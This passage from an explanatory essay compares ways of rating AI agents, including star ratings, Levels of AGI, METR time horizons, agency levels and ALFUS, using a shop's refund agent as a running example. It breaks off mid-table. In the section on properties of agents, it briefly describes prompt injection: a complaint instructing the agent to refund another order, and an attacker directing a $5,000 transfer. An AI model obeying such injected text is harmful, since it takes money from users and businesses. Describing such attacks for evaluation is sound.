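P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often the raters use each level. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Over all five attributes it was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial. The values for environment, observability and actions were each below the researchers' threshold for substantial agreement.

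Cihon and colleagues attribute the low figure for actions to developers adding their own tools or combining AutoGen with other frameworks, which means the AutoGen settings don't show everything the agent can do. A listed tool that runs code creates the same problem, which is a weakness of rating by settings alone.

The kappa of 0.30 for actions may also make agreement look worse than it was. Eight of the ten applications ended up on the same level, so raters would often agree by chance. If the consensus scores roughly reflect how often the raters used each level, chance agreement on actions was about 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean about 78% of the pairs of ratings matched. The same calculation for orchestration gives chance agreement of 0.38 and matches in about 80% of pairs. The raters may therefore have agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration, though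 with only ten applications these figures are all imprecise.

No published test seems to have checked whether independent raters give the same agent the same star rating. The nearest thing to evidence is the orchestration and actions scores, which measure much the same things as the stars. They suggest that careful raters would agree on most programs but not all. A simple direct test would have several people rate the same programs separately, then report their agreement before discussing the differences. Without such a test, a single rater's star rating is best read together with the line of code that supports it.

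### Why the study's scores are not a pure capability rating

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent in AutoGen and changes `human_input_mode` from always to never. The model can choose the same actions as before, so the star rating stays the same, but the human-in-the-loop score goes from the lowest level to the highest. Deleting the logs would also raise the observability score without changing what the agent can do, because these two attributes describe whether people can see and stop the agent's actions.

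Orchestration is close to control, even though Cihon and colleagues put it under oversight. It describes whether the program fixes the order of interactions in advance and whether they have a set end. A cap on rounds matters more here than it does for the stars, because it lowers a conversation's score from the highest to a middle one. The actions score also roughly measures control, and the environment score measures part of an agent's reach. Together, the five scores describe control, reach, autonomy and monitoring, which suits the study's purpose of informing governance. Because the scores are published separately, a reader interested only in control can use just the scores for actions and orchestration.

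The scores are coarse even as a measure of oversight. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and say the answer may depend on what each approval is for. AutoGen also lets one agent talk to the user while many sub-agents work without human input, so a person's presence in the code may not indicate much oversight. Two of the ten applications, AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms on which users build agents with varying degrees of autonomy, so a single score for either is hard to interpret.

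Even with better scoring rules, reading code can't reveal behaviour that appears only when the agent runs in a complex environment, or how the agent adjusts to what its users do. It can also miss a dependence on outside data or a network connection. The study didn't run the ten applications to see whether their scores predicted how independently they behaved, and leaves that to future work.

### When the code is closed

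Raters can't inspect the code of most commercial agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products in their index were fully closed. For the other seven, which include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the developers had published the agent's framework or harness.

For a closed product, documentation can still support a minimum rating. If a developer states that the agent can do something, the code presumably lets the model's output trigger it, but the agent may also have abilities that the documentation doesn't mention. For example, the index lists Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as closed source and records that it can edit files, run terminal commands and use MCP tools. Terminal commands are code, so the documentation is enough to give it four stars, the maximum.

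Documentation is less conclusive for other products. All five browser agents in the index work by clicking, typing and navigating, which suggests a loop and at least three stars, but doesn't show whether they can also write and run scripts. Eight of the 13 platforms for business agents update records through connections to customer databases. Customers design these agents themselves, so one might be a fixed sequence with a single tool call and another a loop. The 20 products that support MCP are similarly hard to rate, because their tools can differ between installations.

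The index included only products that could choose tools and make several calls unguided, so all 30 probably get three stars or more in their most capable configuration. If so, the star scale is of little use for telling leading commercial agents apart, beyond showing which of them run their own code.

Ten of the products display detailed traces of what the agent did during a run. An evaluator can use a trace to raise a minimum rating. If the same kind of request takes three steps in one run and nine in another, depending on what the agent finds, the program almost certainly has a loop that the model controls. A trace can't lower a rating, because the request may not have triggered everything the agent can do.

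Developers disclose less about the constraints that should be recorded alongside the stars. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 products. Three command-line tools ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents do so before high-risk steps such as logins or payments. The documentation for seven of the 13 business platforms describes safeguards that customers can set up, but it doesn't mention a sandbox.

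The index can't replace reading an agent's code where the code is available. Its annotators relied on public information and did not test how the agents behave. Even for open-source products, they read the documentation rather than the code. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the annotators settled 37 discrepancies among 1,350 fields by discussion. This review is a useful check, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent raters.

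A rater also can't convert the index's autonomy levels into stars, because the levels describe the user's role. Claude Code ranges from the first level to the fourth, depending partly on whether the user has turned on automatic approval. Automatic approval changes how often the agent stops for the user, but the agent has access to the terminal either way.

The index uses "None" when its annotators confirmed that a feature is absent, and "None found" when they found no public information about it. Star ratings would benefit from the same distinction. A browser agent's rating could read "at least three stars, from documentation dated December 2025; code execution: none found". Anyone who later gets access to the code would then know to check for code execution first.

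## Ranking agents by how well they perform

The shop's build D gets three stars for its loop, and it would keep them even if its model misread half the complaints. To find out whether the agent refunds the right customers, a rater has to test its performance as well as read its code.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a ladder based on performance. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to describe degrees of progress towards AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on its performance compared with people and on its generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well.

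| Level | Comparison with people | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
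| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so for English writing they include only people who are literate and fluent in English. The examples date from September 2023. A revision two years later renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the examples at the same levels, so their placements don't show how newer models would rank.

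One of the paper's principles is that a definition of AGI should cover what a system can accomplish and ignore the mechanism. A program that answers in one pass and an agent that loops for an hour therefore get the same performance level if their results are equally good. The star scale instead classifies systems by mechanism and ignores what they can accomplish.

To place build D in the narrow column, the shop could collect 100 old complaints whose correct outcomes it knows and have the agent and 40 experienced clerks handle all of them. If the agent outscores 26 of the clerks, it is at the 65th percentile and counts as Competent. If the shop also counts 100 temporary staff, hired for Christmas, as skilled adults, and the agent outscores every one of them, it is ahead of 126 people out of 140, or 90%, and the same work makes it an Expert. Morris and colleagues don't say how much experience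 a clerk needs to count as a skilled adult.

A general system is rated on many tasks and gets the level it reaches on most of them. The researchers judged that ChatGPT and similar models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated these models Emerging overall, and recommended that developers also publish the mix of levels behind the overall rating.

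Morris and colleagues don't set the exact share of tasks that counts as "most". Later in the paper, they expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that is Competent on 60% of the tasks would meet the "most" requirement as first worded, but presumably not the later one. They also leave the choice of tasks to a future benchmark. Ruling a system out is easier, since an evaluator only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

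*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, gives the framework only partial credit on two criteria, because the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification and there is no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks.

A system's level can also be lower in use than in testing. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people found it too hard to write good prompts. The shop's agent might also perform worse in use if real customers leave out details that the test complaints contained.

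### What performance makes possible

Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, based on how a person and the AI share the work. Level 0 involves no AI. At Levels 1 to 5, the AI is, in order, a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that a person calls on, an equal collaborator, an expert that drives the work with human guidance, and a fully autonomous "agent". The Level 5 name is unfortunate because an agent in the usual sense can be at a much lower level. For example, the research tool that investigates a competitor when its user asks is closer to a consultant.

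The paper claims that higher performance "unlocks" levels of autonomy but does not determine them. It lists the performance at which each level becomes possible or likely. For example, the consultant role is likely with an Expert narrow system or an Emerging general one, while full autonomy probably requires an Exceptional general system. These pairings are predictions and are not based on an experiment.

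Developers and users can choose a lower level of automation than the system's performance allows. Morris and colleagues give the example of a learner driver, who may need a car with no automation however good self-driving software becomes. This seems right, and it is one reason to rate the user's role separately from the system's performance.

Morris and colleagues also claim that performance makes it possible to deploy a given level of autonomy successfully. A developer can still leave a poor model to run unattended, but it will fail often. So running without supervision doesn't show that an agent performs well.

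### Stages and indicators for the whole field

OpenAI's best-known ladder combined performance with other properties. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had defined five stages of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Reasoners would solve problems at a human level, and agents would take actions. But a weak model with a payment tool can take actions without reasoning well, so a product need not pass through the stages in order.

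The stages are now mainly of historical interest. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says in 2026 that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That goal is a company milestone, and evaluators can't use it to grade the agents already on sale.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have five levels in each of nine areas, such as language, problem solving and vision. The OECD uses them to describe the state of the technology rather than to rate particular agents. An evaluator could still use the level descriptions as a checklist for each area, provided that she tests the agent itself.

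### A profile in place of a single level

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy runs from complete dependence on the principal to doing all tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment, which is close to reach.
- Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.
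- Generality runs from no ability in any domain to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

An agent's efficacy score depends on how much it can change and where it acts. An agent that can only observe scores 0, and one with constrained impact in a simulated environment scores 1. Each step up in impact (from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive) or in environment (from simulated to mediated to physical) adds a point. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people.

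Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 3 for autonomy, because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and 3 for efficacy, which corresponds to an intermediate impact in a mediated environment. It gets 4 for goal complexity, because it can coordinate several objectives, and 3 for generality, because it works across several domains. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy, and 3 for goal complexity and generality.

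The efficacy categories don't clearly cover agents that act directly through other software. Claude's tools include direct calls to other software, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that these let it act on the world more directly, but their definition of a mediated environment requires a person in between. The shop's build C is hard to classify for the same reason. When it issues a refund, no person intervenes, the money is real, and the program moves no physical object. Raters could reasonably disagree about the efficacy rating, so a plain note of what the agent can change would be more informative.

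The profile also has no dimension for how well an agent does its tasks. AlphaGo gets modest scores of 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, although Morris and colleagues rate it above 99% of skilled players. The closest dimension is goal complexity, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating from the length of the tasks that an agent can reliably do, measured by the effort they take people.

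### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance in just this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
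2. The agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task in human time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2 whatever the value of β.

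The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent takes to do them. The agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

METR's 50% also differs from the 50th percentile in Levels of AGI, because it is a chance of success rather than a rank among people. METR doesn't rank its agents against the individuals who attempted the tasks, so nobody can convert a horizon of five hours into a level such as Competent.

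### Equal stars, 91 times the horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, about 91 times as long.

The star ratings depend on the orchestration code, which METR calls the scaffold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains that METR used a simple loop called ReAct for Opus 4.5. METR tested GPT-4 on an older system, Vivaria, where METR mainly used two scaffolds, Modular and Triframe. Modular is very similar to ReAct, while Triframe uses several subagents. Before each action, one suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and then the code carries out the best one. METR developed Triframe for a later model, so GPT-4 probably ran on Modular.

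All three scaffolds run in a loop. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent could hardly do them without running code that its model writes. Both agents therefore get four stars, with a note that they loop. The rating would be the same if METR had given GPT-4 the more elaborate Triframe, because the scale doesn't award stars for extra agents. Both agents also get the maximum rating on Hugging Face's two three-star tables.

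So two agents with the same star rating can differ greatly in what they get done. A buyer who compared only the stars would have no reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

The factor of 91 is a ratio of human task times and doesn't mean 91 times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are scarcely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 consists of a factor of 8.6 from 3.5 to 30 minutes and a factor of 10.7 from 30 to 320 minutes, so nearly half of it on a logarithmic scale is in the easier range, below 30 minutes.

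The estimates are also uncertain. METR's 95% intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The closest ends of these intervals differ by a factor of about 25 and the furthest by more than 450. Both extremes are unlikely because they require large errors in both estimates, but even a factor of 25 is a big difference between agents with the same star rating.

### How the choice of evidence moves the result

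Any agent's performance level depends on the tasks sampled, the people it is compared with, the threshold for success and the scaffold. METR has published enough detail to show how changing each of these affects the result.

For the January release, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the older set and system, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes, a ratio of 54, compared with 91 on the new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The set also affects the trend since 2023, with horizons doubling every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new.

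The kind of task matters at least as much. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score the answers automatically. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that such tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. METR itself lists most of these limits. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored holistically instead of automatically.

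It is hard to say which features of a task are responsible. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's guess that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks, because it has precise specifications that they can check or because they were trained on similar tasks. But the post's own analysis found little support for explanations based on simple, measurable properties of tasks.

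The comparison group is mostly contractors with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, but they don't know the project, so METR likens them to new hires. Witkin calls the sample "exceedingly small" and biased. If people who knew the project needed a third of the time for every task, all horizons would shrink to a third and the ratio of 91 would stay the same. If their knowledge saved proportionally more time on long tasks, the ratio would fall. METR also had the least human data on long tasks, with measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

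Raising the success threshold lowers every horizon, but not by the same factor. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

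The 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 are slightly less than January's 320 minutes. METR had corrected a statistical mistake in March.

At 50%, Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, but at 80% the two are almost level. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives t = h / 4^(1/β), so a model whose success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer has an 80% horizon much shorter than its 50% horizon. The table implies a β of roughly 0.8 for Opus 4.5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.6. A shop that can't check every refund should care more about the 80% column, and might want an even stricter threshold. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short.

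The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's success rate on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who knows which tasks fall into which group can use the agent more safely than the single figure would suggest.

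The choice of scaffold made no statistically significant difference in either of METR's comparisons. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and with GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR suggests that the commercial scaffolds have little advantage because their developers built them for work with a user who checks in, whereas the tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering further help.

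The surrounding software does matter for some models. When METR ran its older tasks on both Vivaria and its replacement, Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Since METR tested GPT-4 on Vivaria and Opus 4.5 on Inspect, GPT-4 may have had a small advantage, and 91 may be slightly too low. On the new tasks, however, GPT-4o scored almost the same on both systems.

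METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, which is sensible for finding out what a model can do at its best. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the difference between agents' scores comes from the model should use the same scaffold throughout, while a buyer should test each product with the scaffold its developer ships.

### When the tasks run out

Measuring a horizon requires some tasks that the agent fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so the set put only a loose upper limit on its estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also added a warning that measurements above 16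 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A ranking of two models that both exceed 16 hours therefore means very little.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for "AI research"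 would hide this difference between abilities.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do in practice. He also says that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. This is a good reason not to apply METR's hours to ordinary work, which METR also advises against. It doesn't show that METR measured horizons wrongly on its own tasks, because the companies' tasks are different.

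A complaint about a late parcel has even less in common with METR's tasks, so the shop needs its own test. For build C, which makes a single tool call, the shop could use the Tool Dexterity Index, one of the measures that Lassiter and Bent collect. Each opportunity to use a tool scores +1 for the best use, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the index is the average of these scores. Suppose that in 100 complaints build C acts correctly 70 times, issues a wrong refund 20 times, and sends a replacement 10 times when a refund would have been better. Its index is (70 − 20 − 5) / 100 = 0.45. If the shop's clerks handle the same 100 complaints, the shop can compare build C's score with theirs.

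## What a star rating leaves out

Build C of the shop's refund agent makes one tool call and gets two stars, while build E writes and runs its own code and gets four. But only build C can send a customer money, so a manager who saw only the ratings would probably put the tighter controls on the wrong build.

The ratings are correct, but stars measure only control, and these two builds also differ in reach. Reach is one of at least five properties that can vary widely without changing the star rating. A rater can find signs of all five in the code and settings.

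### Five properties and their signs

An agent's reach shows in the functions that let it change something rather than only read. In build D, `look_up_order` and `check_courier` only read, `close_case` changes the shop's own records, and `issue_refund` moves money. The tool list is less helpful for an agent that runs code or terminal commands, because a script can do whatever its environment permits. The rater then has to check which user account runs the code, which files and passwords it can open, and whether it has a network connection. If build E's sandbox had internet access and the key to the payment service were stored next to the order file, build E could issue refunds after all.

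Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account to shop for its user could also drain it. They discuss this risk under flexibility, which they think may increase with the agent's level. But the danger in this example comes from the connection to the bank.

Reversibility matters once an agent can make changes. For each function that changes something, the rater can ask what would undo the change, who could do that, and how soon they would have to act. The name of the task is a poor guide to the answers. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay on coding agents, Osmani (2026) argues that rewriting a payment engine can justify more autonomy than automating documentation. In his example, the payment engine has strong tests and a clean way to restore the old version, while the documentation has no authoritative source to check it against.

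An environment is open if people outside the developer's control can change what the agent finds there. A rater can judge this by listing the source of each piece of text in the model's input. In build D, only the shop's staff edit the order database, but the courier can redesign its website at any time, and a stranger writes the complaint. The stranger could include an instruction to refund some other order. This is a prompt injection attack. Lassiter and Bent give the example of an attacker who tells an agent to transfer $5,000 out of its user's account. Build C, which has one star fewer, has the same weakness because it also reads complaints.

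Lassiter and Bent also list a measure of how well an agent copes with harmless changes in its environment, such as swapped table columns. It is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. If build D handles 80 of 100 complaints correctly, but only 60 after the courier rearranges its tracking page, it scores 0.75.

Build D keeps its memory of a complaint only until the case closes. If the shop saved that memory and loaded it for the next complaint, the agent might recognise a customer who reports a missing parcel every month. It might also repeat one mistake in a hundred later cases. The agent would get three stars with or without the saved memory. A file or database that one run writes and a later run reads is a sign of memory that lasts between runs. The signs of a long run are a high step limit (or none), a generous time limit, and a timer that starts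 the agent without a user.

Long runs also put more strain on memory, because the model has to use facts it found many steps earlier. One measure that Lassiter and Bent collect is how often an agent correctly uses earlier information in the steps that need it. The proposed pass mark is 0.95 for tasks of two or three steps but only 0.70 for tasks of eight or more. An agent could therefore pass on a long task while getting earlier facts wrong in three of every ten steps that depend on them, which is a high error rate if one of those steps sets the amount of a refund.

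The last property is the number of agents working together. Signs of multiple agents include code that starts further agents, and a queue or files that several agents share. One coding agent gets four stars, and so do 50 copies working on the same project. Osmani describes "false parallelism", in which agents work on overlapping parts of a job and produce conflicting changes and duplicate decisions. If the shop ran two copies of build D on one queue and both picked up the same complaint, the customer might get two refunds, even though each copy had done its job properly.

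### The ceiling

For coding agents, the star scale has what test designers call a ceiling effect, where so many get top marks that the test no longer separates them. Claude Code can run terminal commands, which is enough for four stars. Codex also gets four stars, because it has what Osmani calls Goal mode, in which the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews in a loop, and testing involves running code that the model wrote. Both ratings carry the note that the agent loops.

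These two products are typical of coding agents in ordinary use in 2026. An agent has to run its code to find out whether it works, so developers have a strong reason to build for the top level. GPT-4 had probably already reached that level in METR's tests.

The top star rating also covers very different ways of using one product. At Osmani's Level 1, a coding agent asks its user before it does anything consequential. At his Level 5, a manager agent starts up when someone reports a fault, sends out worker agents, checks their output, retries what failed, and calls a person only for exceptions. Osmani lists features of both Claude Code and Codex that support work across much of this range, including subagents, scheduled runs and background sessions, but none of these features affects the star rating.

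Osmani criticizes a ladder for AI-assisted coding by the programmer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building one's own system for directing agents. He argues that these capabilities "don't fit onto a single ladder" because such ladders mix two scales: how far the user lets one agent go, and how well the user can coordinate many. One agent that works alone all night to make a web page load faster is high only on the first scale, while ten agents that each stop for approval are higher on the second. Osmani calls the first scale "agency", but it is closer to autonomy.

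The objection is stronger against the star scale, since Yegge's ladder has a place for people who run several agents. Osmani then weakens the objection somewhat by arranging his own six levels in a single ladder, which he says is simpler. That is a fair reason to teach with one ladder, but it doesn't recover the information the ladder loses. Adding a fifth star for directing other agents wouldn't help for long either, because coding agents would soon fill that level too.

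### Five levels of agency

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers the remedy that best fits the refund builds. The paper covers regulated settings such as public offices, where the law may require human oversight and a record of each decision. It defines "agency" as what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to reach and quite different from Hugging Face's use of the word. It rates autonomy separately, on levels adapted from Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

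| Level | Type of agent | What it can do | Example | Refund build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model-only | Reason and write from the material supplied | Summarises a document | A |
| 2 | Internal | Use safe local tools, including sandboxed code, without access to external systems | Flags missing fields in a draft form | E |
| 3 | Read-only | Read external sources but change no records | Searches case law and writes a memo | E, if it could also read the courier's website |
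| 4 | Pragmatic (reversible) | Make external changes that are cheap to undo | Creates a pending case note | C, if it could only propose refunds |
| 5 | Pragmatic (commit) | Make external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments | Submits a final filing | C and D |

Build C is at level 5 because of `issue_refund`. Build E is at level 2 if its sandbox has no network connection. Their star ratings put them in the opposite order. Builds C and D are at the same level, although one makes a single call and the other works on a case until it is closed, so the agency levels can't replace the stars.

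Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. If a clerk has to approve each refund in build C, the agent has less autonomy, but an approved refund is as hard to get back as any other, so the agent stays at level 5. To reach level 4, the shop could replace `issue_refund` with a function that only creates a pending refund, which the finance team can release or delete. Safin and Balta call this write staging.

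The clerk might hardly notice the difference between an approval gate and staging, since with either one no money moves until somebody clicks. The rater should look at which program can pay. With an approval gate, the agent's own software can pay, and a wrong setting could remove the gate, whereas with staging the agent has no access to the payment service.

Some ratings will still be disputed. In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, but Safin and Balta rate this agent level 4 because people who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. This makes reversibility depend on the people involved after all. Another rater might choose level 5, especially if the document is confidential.

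They also say that a new tool raises agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish for the task at hand. That makes sense for a second search engine. Read literally, though, it would also exclude a tool for deleting customer accounts, because the agent doesn't need it to issue refunds, even though the model could call it by mistake. It is safer to count every tool the agent can call. The levels also don't reflect how large an action can be. A refund function limited to £50 and one that can empty the shop's account are both at level 5, so the record should include any limit.

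This remedy takes little work, because the rater can read the agent's tools and permissions and ask how hard each change would be to undo, without running the agent. Ratings from different organisations should be roughly comparable, because the levels refer to kinds of action rather than one industry's tasks. But Safin and Balta leave empirical validation of their scheme to future work, and nobody seems to have tested whether raters agree on what counts as hard to undo.

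### Three axes for unmanned vehicles

Robot engineers faced a similar problem two decades ago. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents a scheme from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for vehicles and other machines that act on the physical world with no operator aboard. A washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but according to the paper, this alone doesn't give it a high level of autonomy. The scheme therefore rates independence from humans together with the complexity of the mission and the environment.

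Each axis has its own set of metrics. For human independence, these include the share of the mission during which operators intervene and the share of the plan operators made in advance. For mission complexity, they include the number of subtasks, the number of vehicles, and how closely the vehicles have to work together. An axis score is normally a weighted average of its metrics.

Environmental complexity starts with the number of choices open to the robot divided by the number that are correct. In the middle of a flat field, every direction is correct, so the ratio is 1. If only one of four directions were correct, the ratio would be 4, and if none were, it would be infinite. The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. A robot on a bridge may have only one way to go, and if that way is correct the ratio is 1, but the bridge is still hard to cross if it is barely wider than the robot. Huang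 and colleagues therefore add a separate rating for how tight the clearance is.

In build D, if looking up the order and checking the courier are both sensible first steps, two of the four tools are correct and the ratio is 2. But a rater can't count the options for the refund, because the model can enter any amount.

ALFUS would handle open environments and teams of agents better than the stars do. But it probably wouldn't correct the ranking of builds C and E, because it has no axis for reach and includes risk only as one measure of task complexity. Build E would most likely rank higher on mission complexity too, since it investigates a case over many steps while build C makes one choice.

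The scheme also takes a lot of work to use, because someone has to choose the metrics, measure them and set the weights. In the 2007 version, several scales were still "to be defined". The axes overlap, because it isn't always clear whether an obstacle belongs to the mission or to its surroundings. Each programme adapts the framework to its own needs, so a score from one may mean little in another. Huang and colleagues say that the three axis scores could be averaged into a single index, but that the index would probably be over-simplified. They also have doubts about averaging within an axis. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out complicated tactics, so the lower of those two scores may be a better guide than their mean.

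### Five dimensions of agenticness

Lassiter and Bent organise their survey of agent tests around five dimensions of "agenticness": environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The scheme comes from *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), which describes a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level for each dimension. For temporal coherence, the threshold example is a smart-home system that remembers recent settings, and the advanced example is a research system that can connect a new result with an approach that failed months ago.

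A single score would hide how much a standard robot vacuum cleaner has in common with an assistant that uses a language model to manage its user's calendar, travel and calls. Bent rates both as intermediate in autonomy and temporal coherence. The assistant is also intermediate in environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, where the vacuum cleaner only reaches the threshold. The assistant reaches the threshold in learning, which is the vacuum cleaner's weakest dimension.

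The refund builds fit less well, because Bent rates only systems that meet three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting way, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of its environment's state between interactions. Build C makes only one call, so it isn't an agent by this standard, and its ability to send money goes unrated. Build E arguably fails too, because it changes nothing outside its sandbox. Even build D might not qualify, since it starts afresh with each complaint.

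Lassiter and Bent add ways to measure each dimension. One of their examples is an agent that handles returns for an online shop. It can confirm that an item has arrived, put it back in stock, and refund the customer. An evaluator measures how consistent the order of its actions is by giving it the same task several times and comparing each pair of runs. The distance between two runs is the number of actions that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer run. Consistency is 1 minus the average distance.

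Suppose the agent completes all three actions in the same order twice, but only issues the refund on the third run. The first two runs are identical, so their distance is 0. Each differs from the third by two actions out of three, or 0.67. The average distance is 0.44, so the consistency is 0.56. The customer gets the money every time, but on the third run the shop never checks that it got the goods back. Neither the star rating nor a count of refunds would show this difference.

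Measurements like this require test tasks and repeated runs, and some of the others require much more. For example, one measure of temporal coherence tracks how far a system's internal state drifts from a reference state, but an outside evaluator of a closed product normally can't observe its internal state. Each dimension also has many metrics and no rule for turning them into one of Bent's three levels. Two evaluators can compare their results only if they chose the same metrics and tasks. Lassiter and Bent acknowledge gaps in their own work, including the lack of benchmarks for memory and awareness of state.

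The three remedies cover different omissions:

| Left out of the stars | Agency levels | ALFUS | Agenticness |
|---|---|---|---|
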